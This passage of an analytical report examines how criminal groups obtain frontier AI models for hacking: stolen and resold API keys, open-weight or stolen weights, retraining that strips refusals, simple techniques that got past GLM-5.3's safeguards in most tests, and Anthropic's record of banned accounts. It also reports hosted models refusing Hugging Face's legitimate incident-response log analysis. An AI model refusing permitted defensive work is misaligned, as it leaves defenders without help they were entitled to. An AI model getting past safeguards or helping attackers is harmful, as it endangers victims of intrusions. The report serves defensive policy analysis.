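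Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did much the same for money. One used a single key belonging to the victim of an earlier break-in to attack other organisations for about three weeks, including a French retail chain.

Criminals have also run models other than Claude this way. Lyons (2026), in *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree*, describes a fraudster who worked alone with Google's Gemini and stole cryptocurrency from supporters of Donald Trump. He used 73 keys, so losing one would hardly have interrupted him. The security company TrendAI thinks the keys were probably stolen and considers them his only real cost.

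### A reseller that cheated its customers

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group then sold to other resellers.

The fraud is a problem for criminal buyers too. A gang that plans an intrusion around a leading model may get a weaker one without knowing it. Everything the gang sends also passes through the reseller's computers, so the reseller could read the target's name and any passwords the agent has found. A closed group with its own infrastructure has good reason to avoid such a service, though an affiliate with less to lose might accept the risk for $60 a month.

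### The search for a pre-release Claude model

GTG-50020, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking actor, comes closest to being an organised criminal group seeking a frontier model. It had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those intrusions it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The actor then turned to the AI industry. It took one AI vendor's working keys to several providers' models from a system the vendor used for automated evaluations. It immediately used them in place of its own keys to continue attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets. In a later campaign, it tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic does not report how many of them lost keys.

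The actor's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that all the keys the actor stole came from customers, and that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems. An ordinary customer's key would not have given access to the unreleased model, because it works only with the models that customer is allowed to use.

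The failure is reassuring about only one actor and one developer, and Anthropic can report only the attempts it detected. It says other groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes, each of which may have access that the public lacks. An evaluator's key could be especially valuable if the evaluator tests models with reduced safeguards, as METR and AISI have done with OpenAI's. GTG-50020 had found poorly protected keys in an evaluation system, but they happened to belong to a company without access to the model the group wanted.

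### Whom an identity check verifies

An identity check tells a provider who opened an account, but not who is using a key stolen from that customer. Red Sky Alliance points out that if a stolen identity is still valid, Amazon's systems cannot distinguish its use from legitimate use by checking the credentials, because they are genuine.

Stolen access appeals most to the people identity checks are meant to exclude. In 2024 Sysdig found that sellers were offering it to people banned from AI services and to organisations in sanctioned countries. A ban can lead a criminal to buy from a reseller, and stricter sign-up checks may do the same unless providers also protect existing accounts better.

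Checks are more useful against accounts that criminals open themselves. Okta describes a service that claims to sell access cheaply by using the free credits AI companies give to start-ups, worth up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. Criminals collect these credits through large numbers of fake accounts. Providers could stop most of this by confirming that each start-up exists before granting it credits.

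Even a careful identity check can fail if it is done only once. GTG-50020 also ran a scheme against other online services in which victims completed a genuine identity check and the actor took over the verified session. To catch this, a provider would have to confirm periodically that the verified person is still using the account. That is fairly easy when a person is at the keyboard but much harder when a company's software makes requests day and night with nobody present.

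### Keys that expire and keys that can do less

Customers can make stolen keys less useful by using short-lived credentials, which expire after a set time, often within hours. The customer's software obtains new ones automatically. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, most legitimate work on Bedrock already uses such credentials, so using a model through a long-term key can itself be a warning sign.

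Expiring credentials would probably have shortened the activist's campaign and the affiliate's three-week use of one victim's key. To continue, both would have had to keep finding new ones. Expiry protects less against a thief who is still inside the victim's systems and can collect each new credential or create one.

A customer can also restrict a key to particular services, models and amounts of use. The vendor that GTG-50020 stole from had left its production keys accessible from an evaluation system. A separate evaluation key, limited to the models under test and a small daily allowance, would have left the actor with little to use against other targets, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

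Providers set a key's default permissions, and some defaults have been dangerously broad. KPMG cites news reports that a default setting in Google Cloud could let old keys, issued for services such as Maps, run Gemini once someone enabled it. Owners had sometimes published those keys when the keys could do little harm. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* is a discussion on Google's developer forum about a small Brazilian tyre shop that received a bill of about $14,000. One contributor argues that only two controls, neither of them on by default, would have stopped the abuse: restricting the key to other services, and a hard limit on spending.

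Restrictions also fail if an attacker can change them. Business Standard (2026) describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a cloud account's permissions at first blocked an attacker with a stolen identity from using any AI model. The attacker then used that identity to gain wider permissions and enabled the models.

### Spending caps and alerts

A cap stops a key from working once its charges reach a chosen amount, but it can also interrupt the customer's own business. Unit 42 explains that many providers set no token limit for this reason and send a bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may not learn of a theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

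Google Cloud customers could set budget alerts, but these notified the owner without stopping the spending, according to a Tom's Hardware report on a Mexican software firm. The firm normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, and a thief ran up $82,314 in two days, a daily rate almost 7,000 times the usual. Even a $1,000 cap would have reduced the loss by about 99 per cent. In the $1 million case that Google describes, the same cap would have stopped the spending within minutes or hours and made the victim's key much less useful to the mixer.

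The provider has to enforce a cap for it to work. Limits inside the tyre shop's own application would have made no difference, because the thief's requests never passed through it.

Alerts can limit this kind of loss only if they trigger an automatic response. In CrowdStrike's case, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes, and no employee will read an email and cancel a key that quickly. A provider could pause a key when its use rises a hundredfold and ask the owner to confirm that the use is legitimate. This would sometimes interrupt a company whose new product had suddenly become popular, but only until the company confirmed.

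Spending controls work much better against resellers than against intruders, though. Resellers want as much use from a key as possible, so they are easy to notice. An intruder who spends $168, or even several thousand dollars, may not stand out on the account of a company that spends $50,000 a month. Anthropic does not disclose how much the activist's campaign cost the owners of the keys, but it lasted a month on stolen keys, so it probably did not cost them $100,000 a day.

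To detect quieter misuse, a provider has to look for a change in the kind of work an account is used for. If an account that has only ever been used to answer questions about hotel bookings begins to scan networks, that is strong evidence that someone else has the key. This check could have exposed the affiliate who used a victim's key for three weeks. It would be less reliable for an AI vendor such as GTG-50020's victim, whose normal requests may include almost anything. A provider that looks at one account at a time may also see only part of an operation that uses several.

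### Finding and cancelling exposed keys

Secret scanning automatically searches code and published files for keys that their owners exposed by mistake. Owners can scan before they publish, and code-hosting companies can scan for everyone. Scanning would have hindered the activist most, who depended on keys that owners had left in public view, but it would not have helped the customers of GTG-50021, whose credentials came from their own computers.

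Scanning achieves little unless someone quickly cancels the keys it finds. The security researcher hrbrmstr placed decoy credentials on the internet and saw a thief try them on Bedrock within ten seconds of taking them (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Unit 42 has investigated cases in which thieves added stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes. Providers and code hosts would therefore have to agree on a way to cancel an exposed key automatically, without waiting for its owner.

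Slower revocation can still disrupt an intrusion. A reseller can do great damage in an afternoon, but the activist's campaign lasted a month, and the affiliate used one key for about three weeks. Cancelling that key after a full day would have cut the affiliate's time with it by about 95 per cent. Revocation is less effective against someone with a large supply of keys or accounts, such as the fraudster with 73 Gemini keys or a subscriber to a mixer.

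A provider also has to distinguish a stolen key from the customer who owns it, because banning the whole account punishes the victim and may shut down a legitimate business. *Urgent*, another discussion on Google's developer forum, describes a project that normally cost $3 a month but ran up $4,897 in one day through a single key. The customer was left with the bill and a suspended project. One contributor argues that Google's systems should have caught the spike and paused it automatically within minutes. Cancelling only the key and telling the owner why would stop the thief just as effectively as a suspension. It would also warn the owner that other passwords may have been stolen, which matters more than the bill if the same thief is planning extortion.

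### Action against resellers

Only action against resellers would have directly stopped GTG-50021, because its fraud depended on attracting customers to a service that looked genuine. Providers can buy access from a suspicious service, trace the requests to the keys behind it and cancel those keys together. This would also interrupt service for subscribers whose pooled access survives the loss of any one key. Providers can then give the evidence to the police and to the companies that host the service or process its payments.

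Closing one service is unlikely to end the trade. Red Sky Alliance cites an investigation that counted more than 35,000 attack sessions and found a marketplace on Telegram and Discord that resold access to over 30 AI providers. Sellers who advertise on messaging services can reopen under another name and still use keys that owners exposed long ago. Unit 42 warns that attackers could use credentials stolen in attacks on software packages to supply resellers for years. Owners could cut off that supply by replacing the affected keys, which requires neither arrests nor cooperation from the countries where the resellers live.

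## Models run from downloaded or stolen weights

Cancelling a stolen key works because the provider runs the model and can refuse the next request. A group with a copy of the weights runs the model on computers it controls, so its requests never reach the developer. The developer has no account to close, no traffic to scan with a classifier and no customer to identify.

The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, such as trained refusals, and AISI notes that these are often easy to reverse. The developer can later publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Websites that host models can take a dangerous one down, which deters casual users but does not affect copies people already have.

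Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them. The company can watch for misuse and ban customers, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But several companies may offer the same model, so a banned group can move to another host or run the model on its own machines.

### Hardware, skill and a harness

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has just enough to hold such a model. A ransomware group that earns hundreds of thousands of dollars from one victim can rent a server like this. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) concludes that hardware restricts people to small models, which are typically weaker than the closed frontier ones. That limit applies to someone with only a home computer.

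The computing for each attack can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimate was $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, and about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for their own services. A group that rents a server pays by the hour even when the model is idle, so a single attack could cost it much more.

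The group also needs people who can keep the system working. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the cost of finding software flaws, lists computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the model's results as the expenses that replace the provider's bill. A cheaper model can cost more overall if it reports many false leads that someone has to check.

The harness can matter even more. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the researchers' system found all nine flaws in a test with their assistance, and none when it worked autonomously. That assistance took months of design work and specialist knowledge, so a typical criminal might get little out of a downloaded model. The paper raises and answers this objection to its own argument, saying that organised criminals have such skills and that a harness becomes a commodity once someone publishes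 it.

The claim about skills is too sweeping. Many ransomware affiliates buy services because they cannot build them, and one skilled group could run a model without safeguards and rent it to others, just as ransomware platforms rent out their software. The point about publication is stronger, because the attackers the NCSC described in November were already using published frameworks.

### What criminals gain when refusals are gone

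*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026), an AISI study, measured how much more help criminals get from models without refusals, though for fraud rather than intrusions. The researchers asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

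Each test was a conversation of twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages of a crime, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims. The researchers varied the criminal's skills and whether the prompts stated a criminal purpose or sounded legitimate. They ran 20,088 evaluations, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies from one to six on two scales. "Actionability" measured how ready the material was to use, and "information access" measured how far a reply went beyond what a web search would provide.

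Most replies were of little use. On actionability, 88.5 per cent scored one or two, which means a refusal or generic information, and 67.5 per cent scored one or two on information access. Only 5.6 per cent of replies contained material ready to use, but the share was 22.5 per cent for the two open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards.

One of those two was an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, small enough to run on a good home computer. When the prompts sounded legitimate, it had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45, so willingness to help mattered more than ability. The pattern was less clear for information access, where Mistral Medium 2505, an ordinary model, scored 3.11 and the stripped Llama scored 2.85.

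Mai and colleagues tested only the information that models gave, so no model had to run a command or enter a network. They also relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up instead of comparing the replies with real searches. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones can do much more. A romance scam needs mostly persuasive text, which a small model can write, but a network intrusion can take hours of planning and recovering from errors. Removing a model's refusals is therefore of little use to an intruder unless the model is capable enough to do that work.

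A group using the newest open-weight models may not need to remove many safeguards. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the two governments' finding about Kimi K3 makes Anthropic's result easier to believe.

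Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. Screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service but not downloaded copies of the model.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. In its July tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on single skills. It matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

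The latest official measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). It compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, and concludes that the gap has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates a slightly longer gap using an index of several tests.

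| Open-weight model | Measured by | Comparable closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Opus 4.6 (February) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Barry | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026, weights in November | AISI | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 4 to 5 months |

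Closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026 that a few months can mean a large difference in ability. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading American models averaged 76.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

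The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. A criminal using an ordinary account with an American provider would therefore have had less of an advantage over one using Kimi K3 than the scores suggest, and might even have done worse.

GLM-5.3 then narrowed the difference in ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which could also hinder criminals who use it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases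 and cost roughly $1,000 per release.

What open-weight models can do matters more to a criminal group than how far they trail the frontier. The models may always be some months behind, but a small company's network does not become harder to attack each time a developer releases a better one. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, which gangs can buy.

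### Whether limits on access still help

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". They add that even closed models can leak and that others can build equivalents. Criminals who attack thousands of targets can make money with a low success rate, so they don't need the best model. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also believes that nobody can now restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users.

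This is right about abilities that already exist in public weights, but limits on the newest models still keep some abilities from criminals. The two Astra models had beaten Zero Energy by December, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro could not finish AISI's hardest range. The difference mattered to at least one criminal actor, GTG-50020, which kept trying to reach an unreleased Claude model when it could have downloaded an open-weight one for free.

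It is harder to say how long the limits delay attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) warns that the gap between release dates does not measure how long an attacker needs to switch models or how long defenders need to put protection in place. A closed group with its own engineers might adopt a new model within days, while an affiliate might have to wait for someone to sell a working service.

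Anthropic used the delay to give trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix, and Lee's experiment shows that publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, doubted that the delay had prevented much harm. In the autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released. He expected attacks to accelerate, but saw no sudden change in the danger. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept to this view but admitted he was nervous about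 it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

A quiet month is weak evidence because victims can take more than a month to discover an intrusion. The NCSC's November report of attackers using cheap open models also suggests the period was less quiet than it seemed. But the report described faster attacks, not new kinds of attack, much as Lambert had predicted.

### The defenders whom hosted models refused

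Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's test agents is the main example of a defender using downloaded weights. The company wanted a model to analyse the logs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. It tried hosted frontier models first, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the disclosure quoted by Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The quoted disclosure does not name the models that refused. Willison guesses that they came from Anthropic and OpenAI, while *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* identifies Anthropic's Opus.

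In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng concludes from this that open models make cyber defence easier and therefore increase safety. He also argues that some companies exaggerate the danger to get regulators to restrict their competitors. He compares a model to a hammer, which does good or harm mostly according to how someone uses it.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders when they urgently need help, but weaker evidence that the weights have to be public. A hosted model with fewer restrictions could have read the same logs, and OpenAI later gave METR's investigators one for a similar purpose. Privacy is harder to protect with a hosted model, however. Hugging Face's logs contained credentials and data about the attacker, which the company avoided sending to an outside provider by running GLM-5.2 itself.

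The incident also does not show how much harm criminals could do with open-weight models, because the attacking models were closed and had reduced safeguards. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack, but the company ended it by revoking credentials. Hugging Face also had the servers and engineers to run a large model at short notice. The schools that the 3AM affiliate attacked probably did not, so a hosted service would have been more practical for them.

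Open-weight models were still well behind closed ones in hacking. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench, although Ng cited GLM-5.2 and the upcoming release of Kimi K3's weights in writing that open-weight models had "almost caught up" with closed ones. Open-weight models that matched closed ones in hacking would be a better tool for defenders, but also for criminals, who could keep using them after everyone had recognised the danger.

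### Theft of closed weights

A group could try to steal a closed model instead of waiting for an open-weight equivalent. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who take easy opportunities, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

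RAND recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of employees who can access them. It also recommends hardening the software through which people use the model, running a programme against insider threats and hiring outside experts to try to steal the weights.

Limiting how fast data can leave those systems would also help. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at ten megabits per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice the theft. Without such a limit, the file's size is not much of an obstacle. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider.

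When RAND described level 3 attackers as roughly ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million to spend, criminals did not yet have capable AI agents. Jacob Klein of Anthropic later estimated that the 2025 espionage campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. If a much smaller gang can now do that much work, defences that were adequate against criminals in 2024 may no longer be enough.

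There appears to be no public record of criminals stealing the weights of a leading closed model. The best-known leaks came through people who had legitimate access. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that in January 2024 an employee of one of the company's early customers leaked an older model. The lack of known thefts is only modestly reassuring, because a thief who wanted to use a model quietly would have no reason to reveal the theft.

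Most gangs also have little reason to try to steal weights. A stolen model would be a few months ahead of those they could download, and they would still need the hardware and software to run a model whose design the developer had not published. Selling the weights to a state, or threatening to publish them, might be more profitable than using them for intrusions. If a thief published them, other criminals would get a frontier model without breaking into the developer's systems.

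### Tests before release

A developer has the most control over a model's weights before releasing them, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install updates.

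A test is therefore most useful if a bad result can delay the release further or stop it. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. They could warn defenders about the model, but they had no authority over a Chinese company's decision to release it.

Reassuring test results are also hard to interpret, because a model may fail either for lack of ability or because the testers did not bring out its full ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers can judge the risk of a release if evaluations are better at detecting danger than at confirming safety. AISI acknowledges that its July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it did not try to optimise their performance. A criminal group can spend months doing so after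 the release.

### Checks on rented computing power

A group without its own hardware has to rent it, which gives cloud companies a chance to check who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Only the identity check would be relevant to a gang, because running a downloaded model takes far less computing than training a new one.

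Cloud companies can see how many powerful chips a customer rents and how much traffic leaves the machines, but they don't normally monitor what a model is doing. A new customer who rents several large servers and then connects to many unrelated companies' networks would be worth investigating. Some of these customers would be legitimate security firms, which could show that their clients had authorised the work.

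Such checks would mostly hinder affiliates who want a server for a few days. Closed groups that own their infrastructure could avoid them, and others could rent from a company in a country with laxer rules. Criminals could also rent servers through stolen accounts. The thieves in Google's LLMjacking cases had enough control over other organisations' cloud accounts to activate AI services on them, and someone with that much control could rent servers in the victim's name. Limiting how many advanced chips an account can rent without further approval would help, if the company confirms any increase with the real owner.

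### Defences that do not depend on the model

A potential victim can defend itself without knowing where an attacker got a model. Lee's Firefox experiment suggests that software makers could help by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Automatic updates would then protect even a small company with no security staff. They would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, which is how most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began.

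Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to go further and build agents that attack their own systems, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They would confine these agents to audited test networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. This approach would suit large software companies better than the small businesses that gangs often attack, but small businesses would benefit if their suppliers adopted it. The attacking agents would also need protection as strict as RAND recommends for model weights, since a gang that stole one would get both a capable model and a working harness.

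## Anthropic's record of 832 banned accounts

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch what customers do with it and ban those who misuse it, but it can't do this once someone else holds the weights. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of such bans. It studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Far fewer had used it to move around inside a victim's network, but those accounts tended to be the most dangerous. A user's technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous the account was.

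### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, writing or spreading malware, or building automated tools for compromising many systems at once. It allows security research on systems that the customer owns, has the owner's permission to test, or can test under a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). Whether a break-in is allowed therefore often depends on an agreement between the customer and someone else, which Anthropic usually cannot see.

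Anthropic may warn a customer who seems to have broken its rules, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. *Anthropic API usage policy*, a ConductAtlas page that tracks changes to the rules, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 and lists the warning as a new step. The policy also forbids banned customers from returning through another account. This will not deter a criminal, but it lets Anthropic close the new account without waiting for another offence.

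### How an account gets banned

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. These safeguards include classifiers that check requests as they arrive. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the classifiers by default block work that has almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware or copying out data in bulk, and work that many defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic can lift the block on the second kind of work for customers it has checked.

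These blocks also affect innocent people. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how a classifier stopped Claude Code from answering, and how Anthropic approved an application for looser limits a few days later. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that in its own tests, the safeguards on Fable interrupted routine security work that would be no use to an attacker. Anthropic therefore does not treat a block alone as proof of a violation.

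A person should usually review an account before the company closes it, because even an accurate automated check can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose that one in a thousand accounts doing security work belongs to a criminal, and that the check flags 90 per cent of the criminals and 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 criminals and 999 innocent customers, so about eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers.

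Anthropic learns of some cases from outsiders. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. Victims and security firms could help in the same way with intrusions by telling the provider about damage it can't see from the requests alone.

A ban ends an account's access to Claude but does not remove an intruder from a network, so the information Anthropic shares can matter as much as the ban. Guru and colleagues report that the company shares technical traces, attackers' methods and its investigators' findings with partners in government and industry. It also processes legal requests from police and governments, who may ask for the content of a customer's conversations. In the *Usage Policy*, Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but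 the section on network compromise contains no similar commitment. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about cyber operations "where appropriate", and its enforcement figures do not show how often a ban for hacking leads to a report.

The 832 accounts are a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. Anthropic (2026) counts 11.4 million bans for violations of every kind in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason, so the increase is not evidence that hacking grew. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Although the reversals were under 0.4 per cent of the bans in that period, they were about 11 per cent of the appeals, and a wrongful ban can stop a business from working.

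### What the banned users did with Claude

Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because it had enough detail about what each user had done. It summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques used and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods that security companies use as a common vocabulary. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, the aims an attacker pursues at different stages, from reconnaissance to final damage. The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

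| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3 per cent |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7 per cent |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9 per cent |
| Interfering with security software | About 55 per cent |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5 per cent |

The 67.3 per cent figure represents 560 of the 832 accounts. Anthropic had already banned all of them for cyber misuse, so the figure is not a measure of how common malware writing is among Claude's users. It is also not a count of attacks, because the researchers deliberately included working malware that they had no evidence anyone had used. They do not report how often Claude refused a request.

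The last row is more relevant to autonomous intrusions. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and the study does not show how many of those users let the model work alone. Most of the others got help with preparation or individual tasks, and could have used what Claude wrote in an attack they carried out by hand.

A lack of access to an agent does not explain this, since four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. Accounts that used only the chat interface scored about as high for risk as those that used Claude Code, even though the scoring system adds points for tools that can act by themselves.

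### Skill and orchestration

The risk score runs from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues add together three parts: up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection; up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm; and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero, and a provider would overlook a person it ought to investigate. The drawback of adding is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

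To find out whether skill explained the scores, the researchers subtracted the points for skill from the total and compared them with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, which means skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques that someone used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

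The researchers learned more from the stage of an attack at which someone used Claude. Accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method may explain some of that gap, because the researchers say lateral movement is among the activities it weights most heavily.

They expect even this marker to become less useful as more attackers use models inside networks. They think the lasting difference will be orchestration, or how well someone builds a harness that lets a model move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human input. Their main example is the Chinese espionage group of 2025, the only user they discuss with the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many, and several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because Claude carried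 out the techniques in sequence and decided for itself what to try next.

The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on that one case. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts and test it the way they tested skill. Orchestration may also be partly a skill itself. Klein, one of the three researchers, had called building the harness the hardest part of the 2025 campaign, although published harnesses now make that work less necessary.

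The weak result for skill is also uncertain. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and tools, so an expert who gave short, general orders might have looked like a beginner. The study also includes only people Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. If many of the best attackers are missing, skill could matter more than the study suggests.

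The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months of the study period to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A rule change about halfway through the period may also have affected whom Anthropic banned. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on malicious computer and network compromise, effective 15 September 2025.

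The users' behavior changed much less than their risk ratings. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 per cent and use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. If many accounts had scores just below the line between low and medium risk, a small change in behavior could have pushed many of them over it. The later ShinyHunters thefts make it more plausible that attackers were giving Claude more of the work inside networks, but the jump in ratings is a poor measure of how much more.

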